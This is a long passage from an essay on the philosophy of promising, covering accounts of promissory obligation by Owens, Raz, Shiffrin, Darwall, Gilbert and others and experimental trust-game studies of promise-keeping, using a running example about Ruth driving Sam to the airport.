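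Owens uses the authority interest to explain why breaking a harmless promise can still wrong someone. Suppose Ruth stays in bed on Friday, but Sam's cousin happens to drive past at six and takes him to the airport. He arrives early, having enjoyed the company. He has lost nothing by her absence, but he still seems to have a complaint. The explanation goes like this:

1. Sam has an interest in having the right to decide whether Ruth must drive him, apart from his interests in getting to the airport and in knowing how he will get there.
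2. Ruth gave him this right when she promised.
3. She stayed in bed without asking him to release her, so she made a decision that was his to make.
4. She therefore wronged him, even though his other interests did not suffer.

Philosophers call this a bare wronging. The same reasoning applies if the drive would have been bad for Sam. In one of Owens's examples, a long walk home would do the unfit promisee good, but he can still insist on the lift.

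### What Ruth has to leave out

At five on Friday, Ruth is deciding whether to get up. Suppose her reasons for driving Sam, including her promise, have a weight of 10. She sprained her wrist yesterday, and driving will hurt, which counts 6 against going. She would also like more sleep, and another friend has just invited her to breakfast; each of these counts 3 against going. If she adds everything up, she gets 12 against going and 10 in favour, so she should stay at home.

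On Raz's account, a duty combines an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Ruth therefore shouldn't add up everything for and against going. Her promise excludes her wish for sleep and the invitation to breakfast, but not her wrist, because an injury is the sort of thing a promisor may take into account. Her wrist counts 6 against going and her reason to go counts 10, so she must go. If she had broken her wrist and this counted 15, she could stay at home without wronging Sam.

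Owens discusses a similar case about a holiday and a minor injury. He is willing to say that the promisor would be justified in staying at home, because the reasons taken together favour it. But he thinks she would still wrong the promisee by acting on reasons that her promise excluded.

This exclusion makes the promise useful to Sam. If Ruth could consider everything on Friday, he would get only her judgment that day of what was best, which he would have had without a promise. Owens compares her position to that of a soldier whose officer orders him into battle. A conscientious soldier doesn't weigh his own safety against the order, because an army works badly if every soldier reconsiders every order.

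Raz's account and the simpler view that promises are very weighty reasons give different results when someone has many small reasons to break her word. If Ruth had ten reasons of weight 3 for staying in bed, they would outweigh her promise on the simpler view, but on Raz's she could still exclude all of them. Raz seems to be right, since a long list of minor conveniences is not a better excuse than a short one. But which reasons a promise excludes does partly depend on their weight. In an example from Riedener and Schwind, someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee may not reconsider just because she would prefer a glass of wine alone, but may do so if the Queen invites her to tea.

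### Emergencies and broken promises

Suppose instead that Ruth's neighbour collapses at a quarter to six and she drives him to hospital. She is right to do this, but Sam misses his flight. One view is that the emergency cancels her duty to Sam. Hart thought that a person can have an obligation that they ought not to perform. On his view, Ruth still owes Sam the drive even though she is right not to give it.

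Owens defends Hart's view with a case about a scarce drug. Someone promises the drug to a group of patients, then discovers another group in which it would save more lives. He ought to give it to the second group, but Owens thinks he would feel guilty towards the first, not merely sorry for them, and that it would make sense for him to ask their forgiveness. If he had never promised them the drug, he would regret their deaths without feeling that he had wronged them. He also wouldn't feel guilty if an accident of nature had prevented him from keeping his promise.

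These feelings are some evidence that the duty survives, but they are hard to interpret. When Ruth rings Sam from the hospital and says "I'm so sorry", she might be apologising for a wrong or only expressing regret. She should also help him find another flight, but that doesn't settle the question either. Riedener and Schwind explain duties of this kind by the point of the promise, which is the reason to help him that she already had. That reason remains after the drive has become impossible.

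They use the same explanation for what people owe after breaking a promise. A father promises his children that he will stop smoking, then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, but he also has to stop smoking now, because the promise was meant to protect his health and he can still do that. A woman who promised to be faithful to her wife, then ruined the marriage with a long affair, doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate. The promise was for the sake of a marriage that no longer exists, so she can only apologise and perhaps make amends. If Ruth oversleeps until half past six, she should rush to Sam's house as long as he can still catch his plane. Otherwise, driving him to the airport would be no use to him.

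Riedener and Schwind also argue that promises multiply the weight of the reasons the promisor already had. Someone who promises to pass on greetings has a very weak duty, while someone who promises an imprisoned friend that she will look after his daughter has a very strong one. If every promise added the same weight, that weight would have to be tiny, because the promise about greetings adds hardly any, and so promises would make little difference to anything. If a promise instead triples the weight of existing reasons, a reason of weight 1 becomes 3 and a reason of weight 30 becomes 90.

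This doesn't rule out Owens's account, because he can deny that every promise adds the same weight. He says the strength of an obligation depends on the importance of the interests it protects, and having a say over who looks after one's daughter presumably matters much more than having a say over whether someone passes on greetings.

### Promises to do wrong

If Ruth can create a duty by declaring it, it seems she could promise to commit a murder and then have a duty to do so. The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius thought this was impossible, because a promise gets its force from the promisor's power over her own conduct, and nobody has the power to do what is in itself unlawful.

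Riedener and Schwind agree that such a promise can't create a duty to kill, but they think it can still have some effect. Suppose Uma promises Theo that she will kill the person competing with him for a job. The killing would help Theo, but her duty not to kill excludes that as a reason she can act on, so her promise can't strengthen it. But the promise was meant to help him find work, and she can do that without harming anyone. Once they both see that the murder would be wrong, he can ask her to proofread his application instead.

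Owens suspects that many immoral promises bind. In his example, a man agrees to drive the getaway car in a bank robbery, then starts to lose his nerve. The gang decide he is too cowardly to be useful and release him before the raid. Owens thinks the man should be relieved, because he would have wronged them by not turning up. But the man has other reasons to be relieved, such as no longer having to rob a bank or face an angry gang. Owens leaves open whether some acts are so abhorrent that there is no value in being able to bind someone to do them.

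He is more convincing about promises that conflict. Someone promises to have lunch with one friend, and later promises to help another move house at the same time. Thomas Hobbes held that the earlier promise makes the later one void. But she may well be right to help with the move if it can't happen without her, and then she owes the first friend at least an explanation. This is easier to understand if both promises bound her.

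### Promises with no point

Riedener and Schwind give people a more limited power than Owens does, because they think a promise only turns an existing reason into a duty. On their view, nobody could create a duty from nothing, so breaking an entirely pointless promise would not be a bare wronging.

The case of Sam's cousin doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. Ruth's promise had a point, and when she stayed in bed she had every reason to think that Sam needed her. Riedener and Schwind hold that a promisor's duty depends on her evidence, so they can agree that she wronged him. Testing the accounts requires a promise that both people know is pointless. Their example is Yuri, who promises Zora that he will count the blades of grass in his garden, though she has no wish for him to do so.

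They give three arguments that Yuri has no duty:

1. The point of a promise explains its strength, its content and what the promisor owes after breaking it. Someone who thinks that promises can bind without a point needs another explanation of all this, and they doubt that there is one as good.
2. Promises that seem pointless but binding turn out to have a point. If a friend wants holy water from Lourdes, his wanting it is a reason to bring him some, even for someone who thinks it is silly. Where the point really has gone, so has the duty. Leo promised his model ship to Karen, a fellow collector, who has since lost all interest in models. If she insists on having it only to let it gather dust, he can refuse.
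3. A speaker can't even make a promise without presenting it as having a point. "I don't know that it will snow, but I guess it will" is not an assertion, because someone who asserts something presents herself as knowing it. Similarly, "there is no reason at all to do this, but I promise you I will" is at most a mock promise.

The argument about Leo will not persuade Owens, who thinks a promisee can demand performance for any reason, good or bad. In his view, Karen is entitled to demand the ship until she releases Leo. Many people would probably side with Leo, but they may be thinking that Karen ought to release him, and she would not need to if he had no duty.

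The argument about holy water narrows the disagreement considerably. Riedener and Schwind accept that a promisee's wishes, and even his interest in the promisor's moral position, can give a promise its point. Two friends might promise each other to exercise because each wants someone she'd feel bad in front of if she didn't. Ruth's promise to wear a green hat has a point if Sam wants her to wear it, or just wants a say in what she wears. Bare wrongings would be possible only where the promisee doesn't care about the act or about having a say over it, and in those cases Owens's authority interest doesn't clearly apply either.

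### Does a useful power have to exist?

Raz and Owens infer that people have a power from the fact that it would be good for them to have it. The main objection is that this looks like wishful thinking. It would be good if Ruth could cure illnesses by declaring people well, but she can't. Donald Regan made this objection to Raz in 1989, and Murphy has developed it at length.

Murphy thinks the comparison with law has misled Raz. A dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the university's rules give him this power, even if it would be better for a committee to have it. Lawmakers often create powers because they are useful, but the powers exist because the lawmakers created them. Nobody has enacted the rules of morality, so showing that a sensible legislator would include a power to promise doesn't show that anyone has one. Murphy also worries that, by the same inference,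 governments would have the power to impose moral duties on their subjects if it were desirable for them to have it, perhaps because more people would then obey the law.

Raz replied to Regan that arguments of this kind are common in ethics. For example, if people had a duty to give to charity, they would give, and their giving would be good, so other things being equal they have the duty. Murphy answers that people give because they believe they have a duty, and they may believe this whether or not it is true. At most, the argument shows that believing in the duty would be useful.

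Defenders of the power might instead appeal to principles that nobody could reasonably reject, as Scanlon does for other purposes. Murphy tests this with a version of Hume's farmers. On Sunday, Bert and Kurt agree to help each other with their harvests on Monday and Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him on Tuesday, so he calls off the arrangement. Bert has had no chance to make other plans, so he is no worse off than he was that morning, and Kurt saves a day's work. Murphy concludes that binding Kurt does the two of them no good. A power to promise is desirable only because of what happens when people in general accept it, and he thinks such benefits are a reason to pass a law but don't show what Kurt owes Bert.

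Owens can reply that Bert did lose something, because Bert had the authority to decide whether Kurt had to help, and Kurt decided without him. But Bert had that authority only if Kurt's promise gave it to him. The argument is supposed to show that it did, and Bert's interest in having authority over Kurt can't prove that.

Thomas Nagel makes a better case for arguing that something exists because it would be good if it did. He suggests that such an argument may work in ethics, where the conclusion is not factual, if the value is intrinsic, though he admits that it couldn't prove there is an afterlife. Following Frances Kamm, he argues that people are better off having rights against being killed for the benefit of others, even if respecting these rights leads to more deaths, because it is good in itself to be someone whom others may not use in this way. Perhaps it is also good in itself to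 be someone who can give her word. Murphy replies that he can't separate the thought that it is better for people to have this status from the thought that they do have it. If he is right, Nagel's argument only restates the conviction that people have this status and doesn't support it.

Owens has another reply, because he no longer needs the power to exist without a practice. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, he defends a version on which people actually recognise promises as binding, and this practice is justified because it directly serves their interest in authority. This answers Hume's question about where the principle comes from, since people made it. Murphy agrees that a good practice gives people reason to support it, but denies that its rules become moral duties just because it would be good if they did. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, also thinks that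 appeals to value are inadequate, but she concludes that the powers need a metaphysical explanation, not that people lack them.

The objection does show that Raz needed to defend his inference and didn't. But Murphy acknowledges a drawback in his own view. He follows Hume in basing promises on the social value of the practice, so Ruth would not owe the drive to Sam in particular.

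## What does promising have to do with respect between persons?

If Ruth breaks her promise and leaves Sam waiting on his doorstep, he will probably take it personally. He will think she treated him as someone whose claims she could ignore, whatever harm she has done to the practice of promising. Some philosophers believe this reaction points to why promises bind, which they think has to do with the respect people owe each other as equals. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant.

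### Kant's borrower

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who needs to borrow money and knows he will never be able to repay it. Nobody will lend it to him unless he promises to pay it back by a certain date, so he considers making that promise. Kant argues that the man couldn't want everyone in difficulties to do the same, because people would stop believing such promises and the trick would no longer work.

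Kant also argues that the borrower would be using the lender merely as a means. An honest borrower uses the lender to get money too, but lets him know what he is agreeing to. The false promise works only if the lender believes the borrower intends to repay him. The lender can't agree to being deceived or share the borrower's end, because he would have to know about the deception, and then it would fail. This is true even if he would have given the money to anyone who asked, since the borrower never let him make that choice.

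But Ruth meant what she said on Monday, so Sam knew what he was agreeing to. A philosopher who explains Ruth's duty in terms of respect has to show that she would fail to respect Sam by staying in bed on Friday, even though she didn't deceive him.

Daniel Markovits tries to do this by arguing that a promise gives two people a shared end, which the promisor abandons if she breaks it. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, replies that many promises involve no shared end. In one of her examples, a woman who loathes a singer promises her friend that she will listen to the singer's new album, just to avoid another argument about it. She doesn't want to hear the album and doesn't share her friend's aim of changing her mind, but she still has to listen to it.

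### What friends need promises for

Shiffrin thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to promises between strangers, who need some reason to trust each other. Friends and relatives already trust each other, and they still make promises. She argues that they need to be able to:

1. People are capable of close relationships in which they treat each other decently and as equals, and their right to run their own lives includes a right to form some.
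2. This capacity does not depend on the conventions that their society happens to have.
3. They could not have such relationships without the power to bind themselves to each other, by promising or by similar commitments.
4. So people have the power to promise, and it does not depend on a convention.

To support step 3, Shiffrin describes two friends, here called Ana and Ben, who lack this power. Ana badly wants to move to another city, but only if Ben comes too. Ben intends to go, but he has attractive alternatives that she lacks, and he will know more about them nearer the time. They are completely honest with each other, but both know that Ben does nothing wrong if he changes his mind, even if Ana has already acted on what he told her.

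Ana can respond in several ways, none of them good for the friendship. She can prepare for the move and feel powerless, or she can protect herself by giving up on it, though moving may be best for them both. She can offer Ben favours if he comes, but then she is rewarding him just because he has more options than she does. She can try to make staying behind less pleasant for him. Or she can keep arguing for the move, and may end up telling him how miserable she will be without him, a plea that one of them may find degrading.

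If Ben can promise, he can put a stop to all this. His promise gives Ana the right to decide whether he goes, so he doesn't have to be convinced that moving is the best choice. Shiffrin calls promises "conversation-stoppers" and says it would be rude of Ana to keep trying to persuade him after he has promised.

Ben could instead announce that he firmly intends not to reconsider, or vow to himself that he won't. Shiffrin thinks neither would be enough, because Ana still couldn't hold Ben to his decision or release him from it. Besides, anyone who doubts that Ben can bind himself to Ana by saying so should also doubt that he can bind himself with a vow.

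A critic might say that promises are only a convenient substitute for caring about each other more. Shiffrin answers by comparing them with labour-saving devices, which can make a household more equal, though a couple could achieve the same thing by sharing the work fairly. Ana and Ben, however, haven't failed to do anything they should have done. They are different people who want different things, and more goodwill wouldn't change that.

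The example is persuasive partly because Shiffrin assumes that Ben would owe Ana nothing even if she relied on what he said. If he had to warn her in good time or make up her losses, she would be much safer, and he wouldn't need to promise. Shiffrin replies that such a duty would encourage people to rely on each other's remarks just to bind the speaker, and so make everyone more guarded. She also doubts that the duty could exist without something like the power to promise. A speaker can avoid it by adding "but don't count on it", and she asks how this could work if people can't change their duties by declaration. Scanlon could answer that these words change what the listener can reasonably expect, which requires no special power, but Shiffrin's point about guarded speech is harder to answer.

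Murphy objected to Raz that a power doesn't exist just because it would be good to have. Shiffrin's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because she starts from something people can actually do. She makes a similar argument about consent. Suppose someone had complete authority over her own body but no power to let a dentist or a lover touch her. Shiffrin thinks this picture of autonomy is absurd, and that one without the power to promise is too.

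Murphy could still reject step 2 and say that people can be good friends only because their societies have developed a practice of promising. Shiffrin considers a version of this reply in which people have a duty to create the practice. She doesn't claim to refute it, because she thinks anyone who gives it concedes most of what matters to her. The practice would no longer be optional, and people would owe it to each other to keep it up, so Ruth would wrong Sam himself by staying in bed.

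Other conventionalists have also accounted for respect. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) defends cooperative conventionalism, on which the rules of the practice specify what it is for people to treat each other as equals. Someone who breaks a promise treats the promisee as undeserving of equal treatment, which is more significant the more the relationship matters. So Sam's sense that Ruth has insulted him doesn't show that promises can work without a convention.

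### The standing to refuse

Shiffrin asks what people need promises for, whereas Stephen Darwall asks what they must already accept about each other when they make one. Suppose a man is standing on Sam's foot. Sam's pain gives the man a reason to move. Sam can also demand that he move, which gives him a further reason that depends on Sam's authority to make the demand. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal, and he developed the idea in his book *The Second-Person Standpoint*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid and the private ignores it, he not only makes a mistake but also wrongs the sergeant.

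Ruth's promise lets Sam demand something new of her. According to Darwall, she could not have given him this right unless he already had the standing to make demands. Before she said anything, he was entitled to refuse her offer. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Darwall adds that a promisee can demand that nobody force, manipulate or trick him into accepting. He thinks everyone has this basic authority to make demands of everyone else.

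This explains why Ruth can't make Sam a promise that he refuses. She would be ignoring his say in the matter while claiming to give him a say over what she does. It also explains why Sam can release her from a promise, since he holds the claim and can give it up, and why he can complain if she breaks it, since she is accountable to him.

It is less clear why Ruth's words give Sam the new claim at all. The right to refuse a gift doesn't explain how accepting one makes it yours. Darwall answers that people who recognise each other's authority are committed to principles they could all reasonably accept, including principles about agreements. That seems plausible, but then much of the explanation comes from a principle of the kind Scanlon defends, and Darwall needs to say which one.

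### A commitment that two people make

On Margaret Gilbert's view, Ruth and Sam create the obligation together. A woman who decides to go for a walk has committed herself to going, but she can change her mind without asking anyone. If she says "Shall we go for a walk?" and her friend says "Sure, let's", they have made what Gilbert calls a joint commitment. It is a single commitment that belongs to both of them, so neither can cancel it alone. Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, set out her account of promising as three conditions. Ruth has promised Sam something if and only if:

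1. The two of them are jointly committed to endorse a plan "as a body", which means roughly as if they were one person.
2. They created this commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and both know that they did.
3. The plan specifies something for Ruth to do.

Gilbert thinks the obligation is real but not moral. She argues that if a general moral principle required Ruth to drive Sam, everyone would have the same standing to demand it. Sam has special standing because Ruth would be violating a commitment that is partly his if she didn't drive him. Gilbert also believes that every promise creates an obligation, even a promise to do something terrible, although the promisor may have overwhelming reasons not to fulfil it. She can therefore agree with Owens that the getaway driver owed it to the gang to turn up.

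Gilbert's account implies that promisees take on obligations too. In her example, someone accepts a friend's promise to call him and then takes his phone off the hook. The friend can reasonably complain. Likewise, if Sam left by taxi at half past five without telling Ruth, she would have a grievance when she arrived at six. This gives Gilbert's account some support, though the ordinary consideration Sam owes Ruth might explain her grievance just as well.

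Release is harder for Gilbert to explain. When Sam releases Ruth on Wednesday, she no longer has to come, even if she would rather not be let off. But if neither of them could end the commitment alone, he would need her agreement. Gilbert allows exceptions where people have a special understanding, so she can say that everyone who promises understands that the promisee may cancel. But this understanding would be part of every promise, and it gives Sam a privilege that joint commitment doesn't explain. Shiffrin and Darwall explain release more simply, since on their views the right belongs to Sam.

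Salice and Massin object that Gilbert gives promisees too active a role. They deny that a promise needs acceptance, and they think the promisor alone makes it. Ruth made the promise, and Sam only thanked her for it. They side with the German philosopher Adolf Reinach, who argued in 1913 that promises create claims and obligations by their very nature, and that looking for a further explanation is pointless. This view fits the way people talk about promises, but it would hardly make promising less mysterious to Hume.

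### Strangers and business partners

Darwall can easily explain promises between strangers, because on his view strangers already have authority in relation to each other. Shiffrin has more to explain, since her argument is about close relationships. She points out that friends often bind themselves without using the word "promise". If Ruth tells Sam "I'm going to that concert, I hope to see you there", she has some obligation to turn up, but she has none if she says it to a stranger on a train. Strangers can't depend on unspoken understandings, so they have to be explicit. Shiffrin adds that promises help strangers deal with each other safely and perhaps become friends.

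This explains why promises are useful to strangers, but not why a promise binds two people who will never meet again. Shiffrin's comparison with consent suggests an answer. People may need the power to consent most for intimacy, but they can also use it to let a plumber into the flat. It would be odd if such a power worked only in the relationships that make it indispensable.

Gilbert's view has trouble explaining promises that nobody accepts. Shiffrin says that people accuse politicians of breaking campaign promises, although voters don't seem to have accepted them. She thinks that a promisee needs only an easy way to reject a promise, but she admits that it is a stretch to count voting as such a way. Her view also has trouble with an example from Charles Fried, in which strangers send someone a note promising to have only two children, and the recipient may not bother to reply. Shiffrin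 suggests reading such a promise as conditional on acceptance, and doubts that it would bind even then.

Commercial promises are a more serious problem for these theories. Lewinsohn argues in *By Convention Alone* that the leading accounts of promising that don't rely on conventions can't explain how people transfer contractual rights to others and escape debts through bankruptcy. Suppose Ruth borrows money from a business partner, who sells the debt to a collection agency. She now owes the money to a company she never promised anything, and her partner can no longer release her. If she goes bankrupt, a court may cancel the debt even though no creditor has released her. A joint commitment with her partner doesn't obviously become one with the agency, and it is hard to see how respect for her partner requires her to pay the agency.

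Shiffrin could say that the law changes only Ruth's legal duties and leaves her promise untouched. But many people would think that Ruth really no longer owes the money after her bankruptcy, and Lewinsohn argues that Shiffrin's views about contracts commit her to criticising both practices. A conventionalist can simply say the rules allow them. This suggests that no single explanation covers friendship and debt collection equally well, though it doesn't show that the promise to drive Sam to the airport rests on a convention.

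### Threats and unequal bargains

In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang imagines a mugger whose victim has no cash. He makes her promise at gunpoint to post him some money the next day. He is about to leave the country for good, so he won't be able to threaten her again and will have to rely on her word.

Chwang thinks that the mugging victim's promise to send the money gives her no moral reason to send it. People value promising because it lets them take on obligations voluntarily, and the mugger has forced this one on her. Chwang rejects the view that the promise has some weight but that the wickedness of the threat outweighs it. He compares the case to that of a parent who bullies a child into agreeing to have her tonsils out. The surgeon may still be right to operate, but the child's agreement gives him no additional reason to.

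Chwang accepts Gilbert's argument that people can make promises under coercion. Since Gilbert also holds that every promise creates an obligation, she seems forced to say that a victim who promises a mugger money owes it to him, and that he has the standing to demand it. She can add that the victim has no moral duty to pay, but this still concedes too much, because the victim doesn't owe the mugger even an explanation. Darwall and Shiffrin can avoid this result. The mugger can hardly appeal to a relation between people who are free to refuse each other, and if people have the power to promise because they need to live as equals, there is no reason for that power to cover promises extracted by armed robbers.

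But respect for the promisor doesn't explain every case. Suppose Arnold threatens Bill into promising to help Charlie move house, and Charlie knows nothing about the threat. Charlie has treated Bill well. Chwang still thinks the promise doesn't bind Bill, because he didn't make it freely, though Charlie's innocent reliance gives Bill a reason to help. This seems right, and it suggests that coercion undermines a promise because the promisor didn't choose freely, whoever is responsible for the coercion.

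Need is different from coercion. A diabetic who urgently needs sugar might promise to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for a carton of orange juice today. He has little choice, but Chwang thinks he must pay, because the shopkeeper made him an offer and didn't threaten him. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on whether it would make someone better or worse off than a baseline, which might be what would otherwise happen or what ought to happen.

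The comparison matters when a losing army surrenders and promises never to take up arms again. If the victor would otherwise have destroyed the army, surrender makes it better off. But if the victor had no right to destroy it, the demand for surrender is also a threat to wrong it. Chwang argues that French citizens under Nazi occupation could reasonably have denied that the surrender gave them a reason not to resist. An army that started an unjust war and surrenders to a victor entitled to fight on has accepted an offer, and on his view it must keep its promise.

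Friends can also exploit each other without threats. In Shiffrin's example, a project would benefit two friends equally, but one has other options that are just as good and takes part only because the other gives him 80 per cent of what she stands to gain. She is still better off, so by Chwang's test a promise to pay him would bind her. Shiffrin considers the arrangement exploitative, at least between friends. Both could be right. If people in weak positions couldn't bind themselves by promising, nobody would make deals with them, which would leave them weaker still. But a decent friend wouldn't ask for such a promise, and should release her from one he already has.

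Inequality also makes promises more valuable when the stronger person makes them. Children remember what their parents have promised and insist on it, even when their parents are devoted to them. Shiffrin explains this by pointing out that parents decide most of what happens to a child. If a father promises to take his daughter to a baseball game on Saturday, she gains some control over her own life, and he can't take that control back just because he is in charge.

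### Promisees who cannot answer

Shiffrin cites research by Thomas Lyon suggesting that children understand the difference between "I will" and "I promise" by about age six, and that mistreated children learn it a year or two later. Yet Shiffrin believes that parents usually commit themselves around the time of birth to looking after their child, and that this commitment binds them long before the child can understand it.

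Nick Leonard considers promises to people with severe cognitive limitations as well as to small children. Suppose a carer tells a woman with advanced dementia, "I'll be back at four, I promise," and she forgets it within a minute. He still seems to owe it to her to come back. But she doesn't expect him or plan around his return, so theories based on expectations imply that his promise creates no duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard thinks joint commitment theories fail too, because they require complicated mental states that such promisees don't have.

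Scanlon or Gilbert could reply that the carer should come back anyway, out of kindness. Shiffrin distrusts such replies because people usually have some other reason to do what they seriously promise, so a reply that explains away this promise could explain away many ordinary ones. She is right about this, but the carer's promise is easier to test if we remove the other reasons. If he had promised, at the woman's request, to wear a green hat tomorrow, and she had then forgotten and wouldn't notice, it is much less certain that he would wrong her by leaving it at home.

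Hallie Liberto's cases, like the promise left on Sam's voicemail, involve capable promisees. Some can't be identified yet, as when Ruth puts up a poster promising fifty pounds to whoever finds her cat. If such promises bind before anyone has responded, Gilbert has a problem, since there can be no joint commitment while only Ruth knows about the promise. Gilbert would have to say that Ruth is free to take back her promise until Sam plays his voicemail. Darwall and Shiffrin can say that the promise binds Ruth from the start unless Sam rejects it, which is a good reason to prefer a right of refusal to a requirement of acceptance.

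A right of refusal doesn't help a baby, who can't refuse anything. Albrecht proposes that the promisor can sometimes stand in for the promisee. Parents who promise a young child a good education accept the promise on her behalf, just as they might accept money for her. This works only if the promisor is already responsible for the promisee, so it covers parents but not a stranger who makes a promise to a baby. But if parents can accept the promise for the child, perhaps they can also release themselves from it on her behalf when the school fees go up. Albrecht's proposal needs a rule that they may do so only for her sake, and that rule seems to come from their duties as parents, not from the promise.

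James S. Taylor objects to views like Owens's that the dead can't refuse a promise, release the promisor or complain. The objection also applies to Shiffrin's view that a promise hands over a decision. The man who died on the desert island is the easier case because he accepted the promise while he was alive, so one can say that he acquired a right then and that nobody has since given it up. But if Ruth promises at her mother's grave to look after the garden, her mother has never had the chance to accept or refuse. Albrecht's proxies might help if Ruth is responsible for her mother's affairs. Otherwise, it seems better to say that Ruth has made a vow about her mother than that she has given her mother a new right.

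Parents' commitment to a newborn may be more like a vow than a promise. Shiffrin says the commitment survives whatever the child later says, even if as a teenager she announces that she wants nothing more to do with her parents. So the child can't release them, although on Shiffrin's account a promise gives the promisee the power to release the promisor. Elsewhere Shiffrin discusses a parent who undertakes to set up a trust for a child and won't let the child waive it, and she is unsure whether this is a promise or something more like a vow. If it is a vow, so is the commitment to a newborn. That would make her account of promising more consistent, but she could no longer use babies to show that promises don't need acceptance.

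## Why do people keep their promises in experiments?

Ruth might get up on Friday because Sam is counting on her, because she gave her word, or because she is afraid of what he will tell their friends. In ordinary life these motives usually come together. Economists and psychologists have tried to separate them in experiments where strangers can make promises about small sums of money and nobody can force them to keep their word.

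### The trust game

Many of these experiments use a version of the trust game, in which one player decides whether to leave his earnings up to another. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran one with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Suppose Sam and Ruth are strangers sitting on opposite sides of a classroom. Sam can stay out or go in. If he goes in, Ruth decides whether to roll a die.

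| | Sam gets | Ruth gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sam stays out | $5 | $5 |
| Sam goes in, Ruth doesn't roll | $0 | $14 |
| Sam goes in, Ruth rolls | $12 if the die shows 2 to 6, $0 if it shows 1 | $10 |

If Ruth rolls, Sam gets $10 on average, so they both do better than if he had stayed out. But she earns $4 more by not rolling, so if she cares only about money, she won't roll. Sam can foresee this, so he stays out and they get $5 each. The die also partly hides Ruth's choice, because if Sam ends up with nothing, he can't tell whether she cheated him or he was unlucky.

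Now suppose Ruth can first send Sam a note promising to roll. The note doesn't change the payoffs, so when her turn comes, she still gets $14 for not rolling and $10 for rolling. A selfish Ruth would send the note whether or not she meant it, so Sam learns nothing from it and should stay out as before. They are in the position of Hume's farmers, except that they won't play again, so there is no penalty of losing each other's trust in future.

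In fact, letting players in Ruth's position send a note saying whatever they liked raised the share of them who rolled from 44% to 67%, and the share of pairs who cooperated fully from 20% to 50%. Notes from Sam's side to Ruth's had no such effect. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payoff for staying out to $7, notes from Ruth's side increased rolling from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of those who wrote that they would roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have written this but didn't.

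*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* (Deck, 2011) tested whether these players only wanted to look good to the experimenters. It used a double-blind procedure, which is meant to stop even the experimenters from linking choices to people. The data were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

### Guilt at letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than one believes they expect. Let *p* be Ruth's estimate of the probability Sam assigns to her rolling. She then believes he expects 10*p* dollars on average. If she doesn't roll, he gets nothing, so she disappoints him by 10*p* dollars. Let *g* measure how much each dollar of his disappointment bothers her. Not rolling is then worth 14 − 10*gp* to her, and rolling is worth 10, so she rolls if *gp* is greater than 0.4.

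Suppose *g* is 0.5. If Ruth believes Sam thinks there is a 50% chance she will roll, not rolling is worth $11.50 to her, so she keeps the money. If she has promised, and now believes he thinks the chance is 90%, not rolling is worth only $9.50, so she rolls. On this account, the promise affects her only by changing what she believes he expects. The account is a psychological counterpart to the theories that base promissory duties on expectations.

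To test guilt aversion, Charness and Dufwenberg asked players in Ruth's position to guess what chance of a roll the players who had gone in expected. In the $5 version with notes from Ruth's side, those who rolled guessed 73% on average and those who didn't guessed 45%. Guilt aversion predicts this difference, but it isn't the only explanation. The players guessed after choosing, and someone who rolls out of kindness may just assume that others expected it. Promising also seems to have had little effect on the guesses. Players who had promised guessed 63% and the others 55%, a much smaller difference than in how often they rolled (79% and 33%).

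Part of that larger gap probably reflects who chooses to promise. In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, players who wrote promises were more trustworthy than those who didn't, even when nobody delivered the messages. When the experimenters barred promises from messages, average trustworthiness didn't fall. This suggests that people who already mean to cooperate are more likely to say so.

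### Swapping partners after the promise

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates the effect of having made a promise from the effect of knowing that someone expects something. In Jena, Germany, 192 students each played eight rounds, with a new partner every time. Two players first exchanged messages, without knowing which of them would later decide whether to roll. A computer then picked the decider, and in half of the pairs it replaced her partner with someone from another pair.

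Suppose Ruth promises Sam that she will roll, and then learns that she is playing with Omar instead. She can read Omar's earlier conversation, in which another player promised him the same thing. Omar doesn't know about the swap, so he is as hopeful as Sam was. If Ruth keeps promises only because she dislikes disappointing people, she should be as likely to roll for Omar as for Sam.

In Vanberg's experiment, players who had made a promise rolled in 73% of cases when they kept the same partner, but in only 54% when they were switched to one who had received a promise from another player. Their beliefs about what the partner expected did not differ significantly between the two situations. When the new partner had received no promise, players thought he expected less, but they rolled almost as often, in 52% of cases. So another player's promise raised what players thought a new partner expected,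 but barely changed how often they rolled.

Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their word. On his view, they may still feel guilty, but about breaking an obligation rather than about disappointing an expectation, as Charness and Dufwenberg hold. His result also fits the idea that a promise creates a duty to a particular person, because having promised Sam made no difference to how players treated Omar. But more than half of them rolled for Omar, so a lot of the good behaviour in these games has nothing to do with promises.

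In a later experiment, reported in *Why do people keep their promises? A further investigation* (2019), some promisees received the promise only after they could no longer choose whether to trust the promisor. These late promises still affected what promisors did, though less than promises that arrived in time. A late promise can't have persuaded anyone to trust the promisor, so people must have some motive for keeping promises besides repaying those who trusted them because of the promise.

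### Changing what the promisee expects

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) seem to contradict Vanberg, because they found that expectations do affect whether people keep promises. Their 280 participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In their game, Ruth sends Sam a message and he decides whether to go in. The computer then chooses between a reliable device, which gives Ruth a five in six chance of being able to pay Sam, and an unreliable one, which gives her a one in six chance. They both learn which device it chose, but only Ruth learns whether she can pay. If she can, she may give him up to $12, and every $3 he receives costs her $1.

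Now suppose Ruth has promised to pay and finds that she can. If the device was unreliable, Sam expected very little, because he thought she probably wouldn't be able to pay. If it was reliable, he expected more. She made him the same promise in both cases, and only his expectations differ.

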